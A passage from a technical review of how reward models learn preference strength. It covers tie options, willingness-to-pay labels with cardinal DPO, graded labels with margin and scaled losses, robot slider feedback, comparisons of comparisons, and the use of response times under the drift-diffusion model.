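−Z × log σ(d) − (1 − Z) × log σ(−d),

where σ is the logistic function and d is the learned gap. "Better" has Z = 1 and "worse" has Z = 0, which gives the usual Bradley-Terry loss. A tie has Z = 0.5, or half a vote for each side, as in the early work of Christiano and colleagues. "Slightly better" might have Z = 0.75. For a pair with that label, the loss is lowest at a gap of log 3, or 1.1, so the label asks for a moderate gap instead of an ever wider one.

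The method's one assumption, called the wisdom of the crowd, is that the average label for each pair equals the share of the population that prefers the first answer. If 80% prefer A, for example, the assumption holds if 60% of annotators answer "better" and 40% answer "same", since 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.8. The name refers to a competition Francis Galton described in 1907, in which 787 people guessed the weight of an ox and their average was 1,197 pounds, one pound below the true weight.

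On average, half votes have the same effect on training as ties that people break at random. So if people follow the Rao-Kupper model, half votes also turn a true gap of 1 into a learned gap of 0.77. This is an error if the reward is supposed to measure the value behind the threshold, as it is for Liu, Ge and Zhu. Liu, Pan and colleagues instead use the reward to measure the share of people who prefer each answer, and 0.77 describes that share correctly if people really break ties at random.

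Finer labels help because they are less noisy. When 80% of people prefer A, a forced choice gives a label of 1 or 0, with a variance of 0.16. With the tie option in the example above, the label is 1 or 0.5, and the variance is 0.06. The average label is the same, so with unlimited data both would produce the same reward model. For limited data, Liu, Pan and colleagues prove that finer labels never increase the Rademacher complexity, a measure of how well a class of models can fit pure noise. When this complexity is lower, good performance on the training data is a better guide to performance on new data.

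They tested this with labels from a large reward model, which stood in for the population and supplied the share preferring each answer. They then trained two small language models as reward models on different versions of the labels, five times each. This was the accuracy on RewardBench, a public test that differs from the training data:

| Labels | Llama, 1 billion parameters | Gemma, 2 billion parameters |
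|---|---|---|
| Better or worse | 76.7% | 82.4% |
| With a tie option | 80.2% | 85.8% |
| Five levels | 81.0% | 85.8% |
| Exact shares | 81.9% | 87.0% |

Most of the improvement came from adding the tie option. The two further levels added less than one point for Llama and nothing for Gemma. Accuracy on held-out pairs from the training dataset was around 93% or 94% with every type of label. The researchers generated the labels to satisfy the wisdom-of-the-crowd assumption exactly, but labels from real annotators may not do so.

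In a second experiment, *Reward Modeling with Ordinal Feedback* varied the share of ties among 32,768 training pairs. With 25% to 75% ties, accuracy on held-out pairs was 0.4 to 1.7 points higher than with no ties, but accuracy on RewardBench rose in some cases and fell in others. When every pair was a tie, both models failed, since giving every answer the same score fits such data perfectly.

The ties had a much larger effect on the size of the gaps. Without ties, Gemma put 93.6% of the held-out pairs in the right order, but its loss against the exact shares was 6.48 because its gaps were far too wide. With 25% ties, the loss was 0.60, compared with 0.69 for a model that gives every pair a 50% chance. A developer who checked only accuracy would have missed nearly all of this improvement.

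Liu, Pan and colleagues propose giving labels their numerical meaning by telling annotators that "slightly better" means 75% of people would prefer the answer. An annotator who follows this guideline is predicting how many others would agree. A trivial improvement that everyone notices, like the corrected spelling mistake in Whitfill and Slocum's example, could therefore receive the strongest label.

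### "About Equal" in robot learning

In robotics, a tie option can also change which questions a system asks. *Asking Easy Questions* (Bıyık, Palan and colleagues, 2019) studies robots that show a person two possible movements and ask which is better. The robot models the person's reward as a weighted sum of features such as speed and distance from obstacles, and updates its estimate of the weights after each answer before picking the next question.

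Volume removal, a popular way to choose questions, looks for pairs where the robot can't predict the person's answer. Bıyık and colleagues prove that under forced choice, two identical movements are a perfect question by this standard. The person has to guess, so the answer is as unpredictable as possible, but the robot learns nothing from it. With an "About Equal" option, a perfect question by the same standard would make all three answers equally likely. In the researchers' model, people shown identical movements choose "About Equal" more often than either movement, so identical movements are no longer the best choice.

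They modelled the option to declare a tie with the Rao-Kupper formulas and a threshold of 1, so equal movements tie about 46% of the time. They also proposed a better way to pick questions, based on information gain, which is the robot's uncertainty about the answer minus the person's expected uncertainty. For two identical movements under forced choice, both uncertainties are one bit, so the gain is zero. The method therefore favours questions that the robot can't predict but the person can answer easily.

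In simulations of four tasks, each with 100 invented reward functions, the "About Equal" option consistently reduced the number of wrong answers and sped up learning. This was partly because the simulated people no longer had to guess. To see whether the ties were also informative, the researchers ran the simulations again and ignored every "About Equal" answer. The robots then learned more slowly in three of the four tasks, including driving a car and reaching past obstacles with an arm, so they had been learning from the ties themselves. The option still helped when each simulated person had a different threshold that the robot didn't know. However, all the simulated people followed the Rao-Kupper model that the robot assumed.

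The researchers also ran a user study in which 15 people judged simulated movements and 12 judged a real robot arm. Each person answered 15 questions from each method, in random order. They found the information-gain questions easier, and in the two simulated tasks they preferred the resulting behaviour. After each question, they said whether they could tell the two movements apart. In both simulated tasks, volume removal produced significantly more pairs they could not distinguish.

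People had to choose one of the two movements in every question, even when they saw no difference. The study therefore confirms that robots can ask questions people cannot answer and that choosing better questions helps, but it did not test whether real people would use an "About Equal" answer as the simulations assumed.

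## The view that people should be asked how strongly they prefer

A tie option separates near-equal answers from the rest, but every comparison that isn't a tie still counts as one win, whether the better answer corrects a spelling mistake or dangerous medical advice. Whitfill and Slocum therefore want annotators to state how much each improvement is worth.

### What the order of answers leaves out

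Their main theorem is that no training method using only ordinal feedback can always find the model a developer prefers. The proof needs just two models and two prompts. Suppose model P gives safe medical advice but misspells a word in a birthday message, while model Q gives dangerous medical advice but spells the message correctly. A hospital prefers P. A greeting-card company, whose customers almost never ask about medicine, prefers Q. But on each prompt, the hospital and the company agree that the safe advice and the correct spelling are better. Their ordinal datasets are identical, so any method must recommend the same model to both, and one of them gets the wrong model. Collecting more comparisons of this type doesn't help, because the hospital and the company would agree on those too.

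The theorem covers developers whose preferences over whole models satisfy four standard axioms of decision theory. The developer can rank any two models (completeness), and the rankings never form a circle (transitivity). Tiny changes in a model's answer probabilities never cause a jump in its ranking (continuity). Mixing two models with the same third model, in the same proportions, never reverses their order (independence). Together the axioms imply that a model's value is a sum over prompts of the expected reward of its answers. This sum depends on the size of the gaps between rewards, which can't be inferred from the order of the answers alone.

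These trade-offs arise only if training can't produce the best answer to every prompt. To see whether they occur in practice, Whitfill and Slocum tracked the loss on 100 validation examples during a DPO run. The average loss fell, but on 27% of the examples it ended higher than it started. The training had improved performance on some prompts while worsening it on others, without any data on which ones mattered.

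The proof treats every recorded choice as a correct report of the order. It therefore doesn't apply to a developer who trusts the Bradley-Terry model, under which the frequency of people's errors reveals the size of the gap between two options. The theorem also allows for any pattern of priorities across prompts. A developer who is willing to assume that accuracy matters about equally on every prompt can learn from ordinary choices how accuracy trades off against tone. Ordinal data can still be useful, then, but it has to be supplemented by assumptions about how people err or about how prompts resemble each other.

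### Asking for a price

To measure directly how strongly people prefer one answer to another, Whitfill and Slocum borrowed a method from economics called willingness to pay. Annotators pick the better of two answers and then enter the most they would pay to get it instead of the worse one.

The reward model then learns to match its gaps to the stated prices. For a price w, the loss is

(r(A) − r(B) − w)².

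A price of 5 pulls the gap towards 5, whereas a win under the Bradley-Terry loss always pushes the gap wider. A price of zero works like a tie. If the prices are accurate for every pair of answers, the model that maximizes the average learned reward is the one the developer prefers, so the method avoids the impossibility result. The same loss also works without a separate reward model if the gap is calculated with the DPO formula, a version Whitfill and Slocum call cardinal DPO.

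They hired five annotators, a mix of undergraduates and experienced freelancers, who priced improvements in more than 25,000 pairs of chatbot answers. The annotators said naming a price made each judgment take roughly 6% to 10% longer. The prices look sensible in the two examples the paper prints. In the first, one answer fully explains common data structures and the other is a spreadsheet error message, and the price is 6.34. In the second, both answers correctly explain the term "nuclear family", but one is more formal and informative, and the price is 0.13.

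Nobody actually paid these prices, and people may be freer with imaginary money than with their own. Whitfill and Slocum cite economics research that found stated and real payments do not differ greatly. Exaggeration would distort the trade-offs only if people exaggerated more for some improvements than for others, for instance because a high price for medical safety feels like the responsible answer. Doubling every price would leave the trade-offs unchanged. The annotators also priced answers to other people's questions, so they had to imagine the need as well as the payment.

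The prices people name can also depend on how much money they have, so a surgeon may name higher prices than a student without caring more. To correct for this, the researchers divided each annotator's prices by their standard deviation. This puts everyone on the same scale, but it erases real differences in how much people care. Someone who thinks nearly all the improvements are trivial ends up with the same spread of values as someone who thinks many are vital. The dataset also mixes two ways of asking, because some annotators valued improvements relative to a reference improvement worth 1 instead of in money.

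The judgments were also noisy. Annotators agreed about 67% of the time on a small set of pairs that several of them judged. Each pair in the training data had only one annotator, so errors there could not average out.

### Whether the prices helped

The prices contained information that a model could learn. On new pairs, the gaps from cardinal DPO predicted the stated prices with 55.92% less squared error than the gaps from ordinary DPO. Some of this advantage arises because only cardinal DPO was trained to minimize that error. But if the prices had been pure noise, training on them would not have helped to predict new ones.

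Whitfill and Slocum also argue against the Bradley-Terry model on the grounds that the prices cluster more tightly around the middle than they would under a logistic distribution. This is weak evidence, because the model's logistic errors describe repeated judgments of a single pair, and the model does not restrict how the gaps vary from one pair to another.

Their most direct test concerns the choice between whole models. Annotators compared the answers of two models on three prompts, gave a winner and a price for each, and then said which model they preferred overall. With so few prompts, ordinary DPO in effect counts wins, so it favours a model that is better on two prompts out of three. Cardinal DPO adds up the prices. In 401 trials, the sum of the prices picked a model the annotator preferred, or liked equally well, 90.3% of the time, and the count of wins did so 83.3% of the time. The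 two methods disagreed in 48 trials, where cardinal DPO was right in 91.7% and ordinary DPO in 33.3%. (These add up to more than 100% because either model counted as right when the annotator was indifferent.)

The experiment supports the central claim that stated strengths help to predict trade-offs where predictions from wins alone are wrong. But the test favoured this claim because the same people supplied the prices and the overall verdicts, so they could make the two agree. The researchers had also piloted several designs and expanded the one that looked promising.

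A larger test avoided human noise by using an existing reward model to supply the true gaps between chatbot answers in a public dataset. Cardinal DPO was trained on the exact gaps, and ordinary DPO only on their direction. Cardinal DPO's answers received about 50% more reward on average, and it did better after 2,000 training steps than ordinary DPO did after 14,000. Nearly all the benefit came from pairs with medium or large gaps. These results give an idea of how much strength information could help if people reported it perfectly.

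With the real prices, the benefits were much smaller:

| Measure | Ordinary DPO | Cardinal DPO |
|---|---|---|
| Favours the preferred answer | 51.1% | 51.6% |
| Same, weighted by stated price | 52.8% | 56.7% |
| Same, weighted by importance (Claude 3.7 Sonnet's rating) | 46.0% | 49.0% |
| Same, where the improvement is one of substance | 44.8% | 47.2% |
| Same, where the improvement is one of style | 66.7% | 55.6% |
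| Wins against GPT-4 on Arena-Hard | 3.8% | 5.9% |

As the theory predicts, Cardinal DPO does better on pairs that matter and worse on style, where ordinary DPO is 11 points ahead. But both models are close to chance in the first row and below 50% on matters of substance. The win rate on Arena-Hard, a set of 500 difficult prompts, rose from about 19 to about 30.

The results also depend heavily on β, the weight of DPO's drift penalty. The table uses β = 0.1. With β = 0.01, cardinal DPO favoured the preferred answer in 65.0% of pairs and ordinary DPO in 50.0%, while with β = 0.25 both did so in 34.0%. Cardinal DPO scored higher than ordinary DPO on the price-weighted measure at all three settings, so the direction of the effect looks more reliable than its size.

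### Graded labels

Developers more often ask for the strength of a preference in words. For *HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2024), three to five annotators compared each pair of answers and rated one as "slightly better", "better" or "much better" than the other. They couldn't call the answers equal, because the researchers wanted to discourage them from avoiding a choice, but they could reject both as invalid.

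Written guidelines defined "slightly better" as a minor difference in clarity or formatting, or a matter of taste, and "much better" as fitting cases where one answer was correct and the other wasn't. If two answers seemed otherwise tied, annotators had to prefer the shorter one. That rule makes the labels more consistent, but it also records a preference for brevity where the annotator may have had none.

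Whitfill and Slocum object to such scales because the numbers behind the labels have no fixed meaning. A rating of 5 out of 5 is not five times as good as a rating of 1. Still, graded labels can distinguish their own two examples, a corrected spelling mistake and corrected medical advice. If annotators always mark the first "slightly better" and the second "much better", the data shows that the medical advice matters more, but not how many spelling corrections it is worth.

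Annotators for HelpSteer2 often disagreed about strength. Their raw labels had a weighted Cohen's κ of 0.489, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. HelpSteer2's researchers then kept only the three most similar judgments for each pair and dropped pairs where even those were far apart, which raised κ to 0.843. Much of that rise follows automatically from removing the judgments that disagreed. The researchers also excluded from training the 22% of pairs whose average strength rounded to zero, so a dataset designed to record strength still ended up without its closest pairs, much like datasets that keep only clear choices.

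### Margins and weights

Developers have used graded labels in two main ways. Meta's Llama 2 subtracted a margin m from the learned gap d, giving the loss

−log σ(d − m),

where σ is again the logistic function. As Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary Preferences*, recount, one set of margins that Meta tried was 3 for "significantly better", then 2, 1 and 0 for the weaker labels. The margin improved Meta's reward model for helpfulness, especially on clearly different answers.

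Wang and colleagues introduced the alternative for HelpSteer2, which multiplies the loss by the strength instead:

−m × log σ(d).

They used m = 1, 2 or 3 for their three labels. Suppose an annotator calls an answer "much better" (m = 3) and the reward model already scores it 3 points above the other answer. The margin loss is −log σ(0), or 0.693, the same as the loss without a margin when a model scores both answers equally. The scaled loss is 3 × 0.049, or 0.146. The table gives the losses for this pair and three others.

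| Learned gap | Stated strength | Plain loss | Margin loss | Scaled loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 0.049 | 0.693 | 0.146 |
| 3 | 1 | 0.049 | 0.127 | 0.049 |
| 1 | 3 | 0.313 | 2.127 | 0.940 |
| −3 | 3 | 3.049 | 6.002 | 9.146 |

The margin loss trains the model to make the gap larger than the stated strength. When that strength is 3, the loss keeps pushing hard on a correctly ordered pair until the gap is well past 3. The scaled loss trains the model to fix mistakes on strong preferences first. It is mild once the order is right, but it penalizes a reversed strong preference about 1.5 times as much as the margin loss does. Wang and colleagues think the scaled loss is safer, because a high loss on a correct prediction can push the model away from things it has already learned. They also expect it to be less sensitive to annotators' mistakes, which are more common among slight preferences.

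The difference is clearest when people are divided. Suppose that 75 of 100 annotators prefer A and 25 prefer B. The margin loss is lowest at a gap of about 1.8 if they all say "slightly better" and about 3.7 if they all say "much better". The scaled loss is lowest at a gap of 1.1 in both cases, as in the plain Bradley-Terry model, because the weights on the two sides cancel. The weights then matter only if the network can't fit every pair well or if training stops early.

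If one side's preferences are stronger than the other's, the scaled loss can reverse the ranking. Suppose 60 annotators find A slightly better and 40 find B much better. The 40 strong votes count three times each, so B wins by 120 to 60 and gets the higher score. Under the margin loss, A still scores about 0.4 higher. The developer may want a strongly affected minority to outweigh a nearly indifferent majority, but the scaled loss assumes that "much better" is worth three times "slightly better" and that everyone uses the words in the same way. HelpSteer2's filter removes pairs on which annotators disagree this much, though the same conflict can still arise between similar pairs.

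Annotators may not all use the words in the same way. For *HelpSteer3-Preference*, Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) collected over 40,000 graded pairs from more than 6,400 annotators and again used the scaled loss. One company's annotators labeled the general, science and coding prompts, and their labels peaked at "better" in each direction. Another company's annotators labeled the prompts in languages other than English, and their average labels peaked at zero. The researchers suspect that the first company may have trained its annotators to give stronger judgments. The multilingual prompts may also have been easier, which would make the answers more alike. If the cause was training, the scaled loss gave the first company's annotators extra influence for no good reason.

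### What graded labels have achieved

For HelpSteer2, Wang and colleagues trained the same 70-billion-parameter language model with each loss and tested it on RewardBench. The plain and margin losses both scored 91.5%, and the scaled loss scored 92.7%. When the model had first learned to predict ratings of single answers, the scores were 92.7%, 93.0% and 93.7%, in the same order. The scaled loss led both times by only about one point, and the researchers had used RewardBench scores to choose the best saved version of each model. With DPO, the plain, margin and scaled losses gave almost identical results on Arena-Hard, at 52.8%, 52.6% and 52.9%.

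RewardBench is also an odd test of whether a reward model has learned the strength of preferences, since it checks only whether the better answer gets the higher score. A model that learned the right gap between every pair of scores might do no better on it than one that learned only the order. The small improvements therefore show that strength labels can help a model learn the order, perhaps by directing it towards the more reliable pairs, but they don't show whether its gaps are more accurate.

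Afsharrad and colleagues have a different objection, that neither loss comes from a model of how people choose a label. Developers therefore have to guess whether a strong preference should count twice or three times as much as a weak one. Their proposal amounts to the Rao-Kupper model of ties with more thresholds for the finer labels, and it learns all the thresholds from the data.

Suppose that annotators call two items about equal when the perceived gap between them is less than 0.5, call one slightly better when the gap is between 0.5 and 2, and call it much better when the gap is larger. If the true gap is 1 in favour of A, they call A much better with probability 0.27, slightly better with probability 0.35, and about equal to B with probability 0.20. They prefer B with probability 0.18. Training adjusts the thresholds and the rewards together to make the observed labels as likely as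 possible.

On held-out data, the method predicted about 85% of labels to within one level, and on standard benchmarks it matched or beat the margin and scaled losses. That standard is lenient, because a prediction of "better" counts as right even when the annotator wrote "slightly better" or "much better". Because all annotators share one set of thresholds, the method can't correct for a person or company that uses strong labels more freely than others.

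### Sliders for robots

A slider lets people give finer answers than three or four labels allow. In *Learning Reward Functions from Scale Feedback* (Wilde, Bıyık and colleagues, 2021), people compared two robot movements by moving a slider between −1 (a strong preference for one) and 1 (a strong preference for the other), with 0 for no preference.

The model has one extra number per person, the saturation α, to account for differences in how people use the scale. If the largest possible gap between two movements is 10 and α is 0.7, the person pushes the slider all the way for any gap of 7 or more. Below that, the slider moves in proportion to the gap, so a gap of 3.5 puts it halfway. Someone with a lower α gives strong answers for smaller gaps. The robot estimates α along with the person's reward, so it can, in principle, tell someone who tends to give strong answers from someone who cares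 a lot. This only works if each person answers enough questions and everyone's use of the slider has this simple shape.

A robot that has to learn the weights of features such as speed and height can learn much more from a slider answer than from a choice. If people answer without error, a choice of A only rules out the weights that would make B better. A slider answer short of the end gives the exact size of the gap between A and B relative to the person's scale, which leaves far fewer possible weights.

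In 284 simulated runs of a driving task, Wilde and colleagues compared the slider with choices that included "About Equal". After 20 well-chosen questions, the similarity between the learned and true weights was 0.86 with the slider and 0.77 with choices, where 1 is perfect. The robot's final behaviour earned 100% of the possible reward with the slider and 97% with choices, so even fairly inaccurate weights were enough to find nearly the best route.

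The researchers then asked people to train a robot arm to serve a drink, with 18 participants in one study and 14 in another. Everyone answered ten questions with each method. The rewards learned from the slider predicted participants' later answers significantly better than those learned from choices, but in the main analysis the later answers were also given with the slider. Participants didn't rate the robot's learned movements significantly higher with either method. They found choices easier than the slider, and didn't find the slider more expressive.

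Real slider answers were also noisier than the simulated ones. The simulations assumed an error with a standard deviation of 0.1, but pilot trials suggested 0.35. With that much error, a person whose true answer is 0.5 will often put the slider anywhere between 0.15 and 0.85. The slider still helped the robot to predict people, but much of its apparent precision is lost when real people use it.

### Comparing two comparisons

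People may find it easier to say which of two preferences is stronger than to put a number on either. In *Comparing Comparisons*, Feng, Jiang and colleagues (2025) show people two pairs of robot behaviours and ask which pair is easier to tell apart. People then pick the better behaviour in that pair and skip the other pair. They found that these "distinguishability queries" can make learning faster and the task more pleasant, particularly in classical control problems, such as balancing a pole, where the strength of preferences matters for choosing well.

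Whitfill and Slocum's objection to choice frequencies also applies to distinguishability queries, since a difference that is easy to see may not be important. These queries should work better for robots, where a larger difference in behaviour usually means a larger difference in reward.

Chittepu, Singhal and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Margin RLHF via Preference over Preferences*, ask which of two preferences is stronger, the preference for A over B or the preference for C over D. The two pairs can come from different prompts, so the answers provide the comparisons of strength across prompts that ordinal data lacks. In the example of the hospital and the greeting-card company, a single such question would reveal which model each wants.

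Knowing which of two improvements is larger wouldn't always be enough. Suppose one model fixes a medical error and another fixes two spelling mistakes. Even if the medical fix is a larger improvement than either spelling fix, the two spelling fixes together might outweigh it. Many comparisons of differences can narrow down how such sums compare, but a single price or ratio settles it at once. Kaufmann and colleagues describe a method that asks for ratios, in which people sort options into tiers such as good, acceptable and dangerous, and then state, for example, that the step from acceptable to dangerous is twice as large as the step from good to acceptable.

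To train on these answers, Chittepu and colleagues use the learned gap of the weaker preference as the margin for the stronger one:

−log σ(gap of the stronger − gap of the weaker).

The training step treats the weaker gap as a fixed number, because otherwise the model could reduce the loss by reversing the weaker preference. The researchers also cap the margin, because the loss became unstable without a cap.

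They tested the method by training a small Llama model with DPO on UltraFeedback, a dataset in which language models had scored each answer. They treated the difference between two answers' scores as the true strength of the preference, and used it to determine which of two preferences was stronger. They paired the preferences either at random, so that strong preferences appeared more often as the stronger one, or so that every preference had the same number of weaker partners. They then used a larger reward model to compare each model's answers with those of a model trained with ordinary DPO.

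| Training | Correlation with true strength | Picks the better answer | Win rate against ordinary DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary DPO | 0.29 | 71.2% | – |
| True strength as a margin | 0.34 | 71.9% | 61.3% |
| True strength as a weight | 0.34 | 72.1% | 53.7% |
| Compared preferences, random | 0.36 | 71.1% | 62.4% |
| Compared preferences, balanced | 0.24 | 80.0% | 57.8% |

The balanced version was by far the best at picking the better answer, but the gaps between its scores were the least accurate. It got more of the weak preferences right at the expense of the strong ones. The chatbot trained with the random version wrote better answers, so a developer who judged reward models only by how often they pick the better answer would have chosen the worse one for training.

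Comparing preferences at random worked slightly better than using the true strengths as margins, even though the comparisons were made from those strengths and contain less information. So at least part of the benefit must come from the way the method trains, or from seeing each preference in several combinations, rather than from better knowledge of strength. Margins also led to much better answers than weights here, but weights did better than margins on RewardBench in the HelpSteer2 experiments, so neither loss is clearly better.

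In a second test, GPT-4.1-mini compared the strength of the preferences. With 5,000 preferences from the dataset, the random version beat ordinary DPO in 62.2% of comparisons, while the version with margins from the original scores beat it in 56.9%. The model's ability to pick the better answer hardly changed. These results show that the method can work with a judge that doesn't have the exact scores. No human annotators took part in either test, so it is still unknown whether people would answer such questions reliably. Answering them would also take more effort than making an ordinary comparison, because a person may have to read two prompts and four answers to give one reply.

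All these methods require new annotations, which a developer with a large archive of ordinary choices doesn't have. Kaufmann and colleagues therefore prefer to infer strength from information in existing datasets.

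## Inferring strength from response times and agreement between annotators

People tend to decide quickly when one option is much better and slowly when the options are close. Annotation software can record how long each answer takes without giving annotators extra work. When several annotators judge the same pair, their agreement may also indicate how strong the preference is. Researchers have used both signals to estimate preference strength, which a single choice doesn't show.

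### The drift-diffusion model

The drift-diffusion model, a standard account in psychology of how people choose between two options, links response times to the strength of preferences. In the model, a person choosing between A and B starts with no evidence and accumulates it over time. The total changes at a steady rate, called the drift, plus random noise. The drift equals the true gap d, so the total tends to rise if A is better and fall if B is better. The person picks A when the total reaches a barrier at +a, and B when it reaches −a. A more cautious person has a larger a.

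Sawarni, Sarmasarkar and Syrgkanis (2025), in *Preference Learning with Response Time*, give the resulting formulas for noise of one unit:

P(person chooses A) = 1 / (1 + e^(−2ad)),

mean time = a × tanh(ad) / d.

Here tanh is the hyperbolic tangent, an S-shaped function that runs from −1 to 1. When d = 0, the mean time is a². The first formula is the Bradley-Terry model with the gap multiplied by 2a. The table uses a barrier of 1, so a gap of 1 in the table corresponds to a Bradley-Terry gap of 2. Its units of time are arbitrary.

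| True gap | Chance of choosing A | Mean time | Standard deviation of time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.500 | 1.00 | 0.82 |
| 0.1 | 0.550 | 1.00 | 0.81 |
| 1 | 0.881 | 0.76 | 0.58 |
| 3 | 0.998 | 0.33 | 0.19 |

Response times hardly distinguish a weak preference from indifference. For the expected difference between a gap of 0.1 and a gap of zero to be as large as the standard error of our average, we need about 100 choices or about 60,000 response times. For large gaps, response times are more informative than choices. Telling a gap of 3 from a gap of 4 by the same standard takes about 540 choices but only five response times, because the person picks A almost every time in both cases but decides faster when the gap is 4.

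Response times can also help separate strong preferences from careful choices. Suppose two people have the same amount of noise. One with a gap of 1 and a barrier of 2 chooses A 98.2% of the time, as does one with a gap of 2 and a barrier of 1, but the first takes 1.93 units of time on average and the second only 0.48. Doubling a person's gap, barrier and noise together changes neither the choices nor the times, so the gap can still be estimated only relative to the noise.

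The model also assumes that evidence accumulates faster when the choice matters more. But annotators may spot the spelling mistake in Whitfill and Slocum's example faster than the dangerous medical advice, and the model would then infer a stronger preference for correcting the spelling than for correcting the advice.

### Estimating rewards from choices and times

If we count a choice of A as +1 and a choice of B as −1, then with a barrier of 1 and a gap of d, the average choice is tanh(d) and the average response time is tanh(d)/d. Dividing the first by the second gives d. For a gap of 3, for example, the average choice is 0.995 and the average response time is 0.332, and their ratio is 3.

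Preference datasets usually contain only one judgment per pair, so there is nothing to average. Kaufmann and colleagues describe an earlier method that gets averages by asking the same question many times. Sawarni and colleagues instead train a model to predict the mean time for each pair from its features. A straightforward way to learn the reward gap from these predictions is to minimize the average of (choice − gap × predicted time)², but any error in the predicted time then directly affects the reward. If the predicted times are 10% too high, the learned gaps are 9% too low.

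Their solution is a loss that corrects for such errors. Write y for the choice, T for the recorded time, t for the predicted time, r₀ for a rough first estimate of the gap and r for the final estimate. The loss is

(y − (T − t) × r₀ − r × t)².

If the predicted time and the first estimate are both 10% too high, the final estimate is only 0.9% too high, because the remaining error depends on the product of those two errors. Statisticians call a loss with this property Neyman-orthogonal. The first estimate can come from an ordinary Bradley-Terry model.

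Sawarni and colleagues prove that when rewards are weighted sums of features and the dataset is large, the variance of an estimate based only on choices grows exponentially with the size of the rewards. The variance grows much more slowly if the estimate also uses response times. Their formulas imply that using response times would reduce the number of comparisons needed for a given precision by less than 1% if every pair had a reward gap of 0.1, by about 45% if every gap were 1, and by about 97% if every gap were 3.

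The researchers tested the method in simulations, including one in which random neural networks generated the true rewards for 2,000 pairs. With a barrier of 0.5, using response times reduced the average squared error of the learned rewards from 13.1 to 9.3. With a barrier of 2.5, which makes choices more consistent, it reduced the error from 20.2 to 10.1. The true reward lost by picking the option with the higher learned reward fell by only 15% and 18%, respectively, so using the times improved the estimated reward gaps more than the decisions based on them. Another test used AI-generated images from a public dataset, but generated the choices and times from a reward model and the drift-diffusion formulas. None of these experiments tested the method on real annotators' response times.

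Echenique, Fallah and Jordan (2025), in *A General Framework for Estimating Preferences Using Response Time Data*, use the same ratio in a simpler loss,

T × r²/2 − y × r.

On average this is smallest when r equals the mean choice divided by the mean time. The method also works for some other models of decision making, as long as the family of functions being fitted includes this ratio. For the drift-diffusion model with a weighted sum of features, the error has a proven bound that halves when the number of judgments doubles.

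They also used real response times, from an experiment in which people chose between a smaller sum of money today and a larger sum later. They fitted the model to 100 of each person's choices and predicted 40 others with an average error rate of 6%, which was lower than the error rate from choices alone. Including response times also raised the estimates of how much people valued later payments. Data from real people are better evidence than a simulation, but the options differed only in amount and delay. Annotators comparing two long chatbot answers may spend most of their time reading, and the formulas cover only the time spent deciding.

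### Annotators who differ from one another

Both estimators assume that everyone whose answers are pooled has the same preferences, apart from differences that the recorded features capture. Echenique, Fallah and colleagues (2026) drop this assumption in *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*. They aim to estimate the average gap across anonymous annotators who have different preferences and may each answer only one question.

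Suppose that 60% of annotators prefer A with a gap of 1, and 40% prefer B with a gap of 3. With a barrier of 1, A wins about 53% of the votes, so a Bradley-Terry model scores A higher. But the average gap is 0.6 × 1 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6, in favour of B. More votes wouldn't correct this, since the majority prefers A. Response times would help show the difference in strength, because annotators who prefer B decide in less than half the time.

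The method multiplies each choice by a weight that is large for quick answers and close to zero for very slow ones. In the example, the weight averages 1.3 among those who prefer A and 3.0 among those who prefer B, and the average of the weighted choices is exactly −0.6. Echenique and colleagues derive this weight for any barrier and prove that no other smooth weight gives the right average for every gap. They estimate the barrier from the quickest answers, since very quick answers are rarer when the barrier is higher. Their estimates of the average approach the true value as the number of annotators grows, if all annotators have the same barrier.

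That condition is hard to meet. An annotator with a gap of 1 and a barrier of 0.5 takes 0.23 units of time on average, less than the 0.33 taken by one with a gap of 3 and a barrier of 1. The method would therefore count haste as a strong preference. A careless annotator who always clicks the first answer within a second would have an especially large influence on the result. Even with equal barriers, the average measures how much each person cares relative to their own noise, and treats that noise as the same unit for everyone.

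In simulations that met the condition, the error of the new estimate kept falling as data accumulated, while the error of the choice-only estimate stopped falling. The researchers also tested the method on 13,793 choices by 98 people from the experiment on delayed payments. They estimated each person's preferences from that person's choices, averaged the results, and then tried to recover the direction of this average from anonymous choices. With 5,000 choices, the new method's cosine similarity with the target was about 0.998, compared with 0.993 to 0.994 for Bradley-Terry. Real response times improved the estimate, but the practical benefit was small because the choice-only estimate was already very close to the target.

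### Ranking comparisons by strength

ResponseRank, a method by Kaufmann and colleagues, assumes only that among similar comparisons, such as those by a single annotator, quicker answers tend to reflect stronger preferences. It doesn't rely on an exact formula for response times. It divides the comparisons into groups, ranks each group from quickest to slowest, and trains the reward model to give larger gaps to the quicker comparisons in each group. Because it uses only the order of the times, it doesn't matter whether an annotator is generally fast or slow, or whether one answer took ten minutes because of a phone call.

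The last item in every ranking is an artificial comparison with a gap fixed at zero. Every real comparison ranks above this anchor, so training pushes the gap between the chosen and the rejected answer above zero, and the model learns the direction of each preference.

The loss comes from the Plackett-Luce model, which extends Bradley-Terry from pairs to rankings. The model treats a ranking as a series of choices, first of the top item from the whole group and then of each next item from those that remain. The probability that an item with gap d comes next is e^d divided by the sum of the same quantity over all the remaining items. The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability of the whole ranking.

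Suppose an annotator answers three comparisons and the reward model gives them gaps of 2, 1 and 0.5. If the annotator was quickest on the first and slowest on the third, the probability of the ranking is

7.39/12.76 × 2.72/5.37 × 1.65/2.65 = 0.18,

and the loss is 1.70. If the annotator was instead slowest on the first and quickest on the third, the probability is 0.03 and the loss is 3.58. The total Bradley-Terry loss is 0.91 in both cases, because it depends only on the choices.

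When a group contains a single comparison, the ranking has only that comparison and the anchor, so the probability is e^d/(e^d + 1), the Bradley-Terry formula. A developer can therefore mix comparisons that have a strength signal with others that don't.

### Measuring whether the gaps are right

Kaufmann and colleagues call their correlation between the sizes of true and learned gaps the Pearson Distance Correlation. A value of 1 means the sizes match exactly after rescaling and adding a constant, and 0 means they are uncorrelated.

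Unlike accuracy, distance correlation measures how well a model captures the sizes of preferences and ignores their direction. A model that scores three answers 1, 10 and 1,000 when their true values are 1, 2 and 3 puts every pair in the right order, but its distance correlation is only 0.51. A model that reverses every preference but gets all the sizes right has a distance correlation of 1, so researchers need to report accuracy as well. Calculating distance correlation also requires the true values, which real datasets lack. Kaufmann and colleagues suggest training a Bradley-Terry model on a large dataset and treating its rewards as the true values when testing methods on smaller parts of the data.

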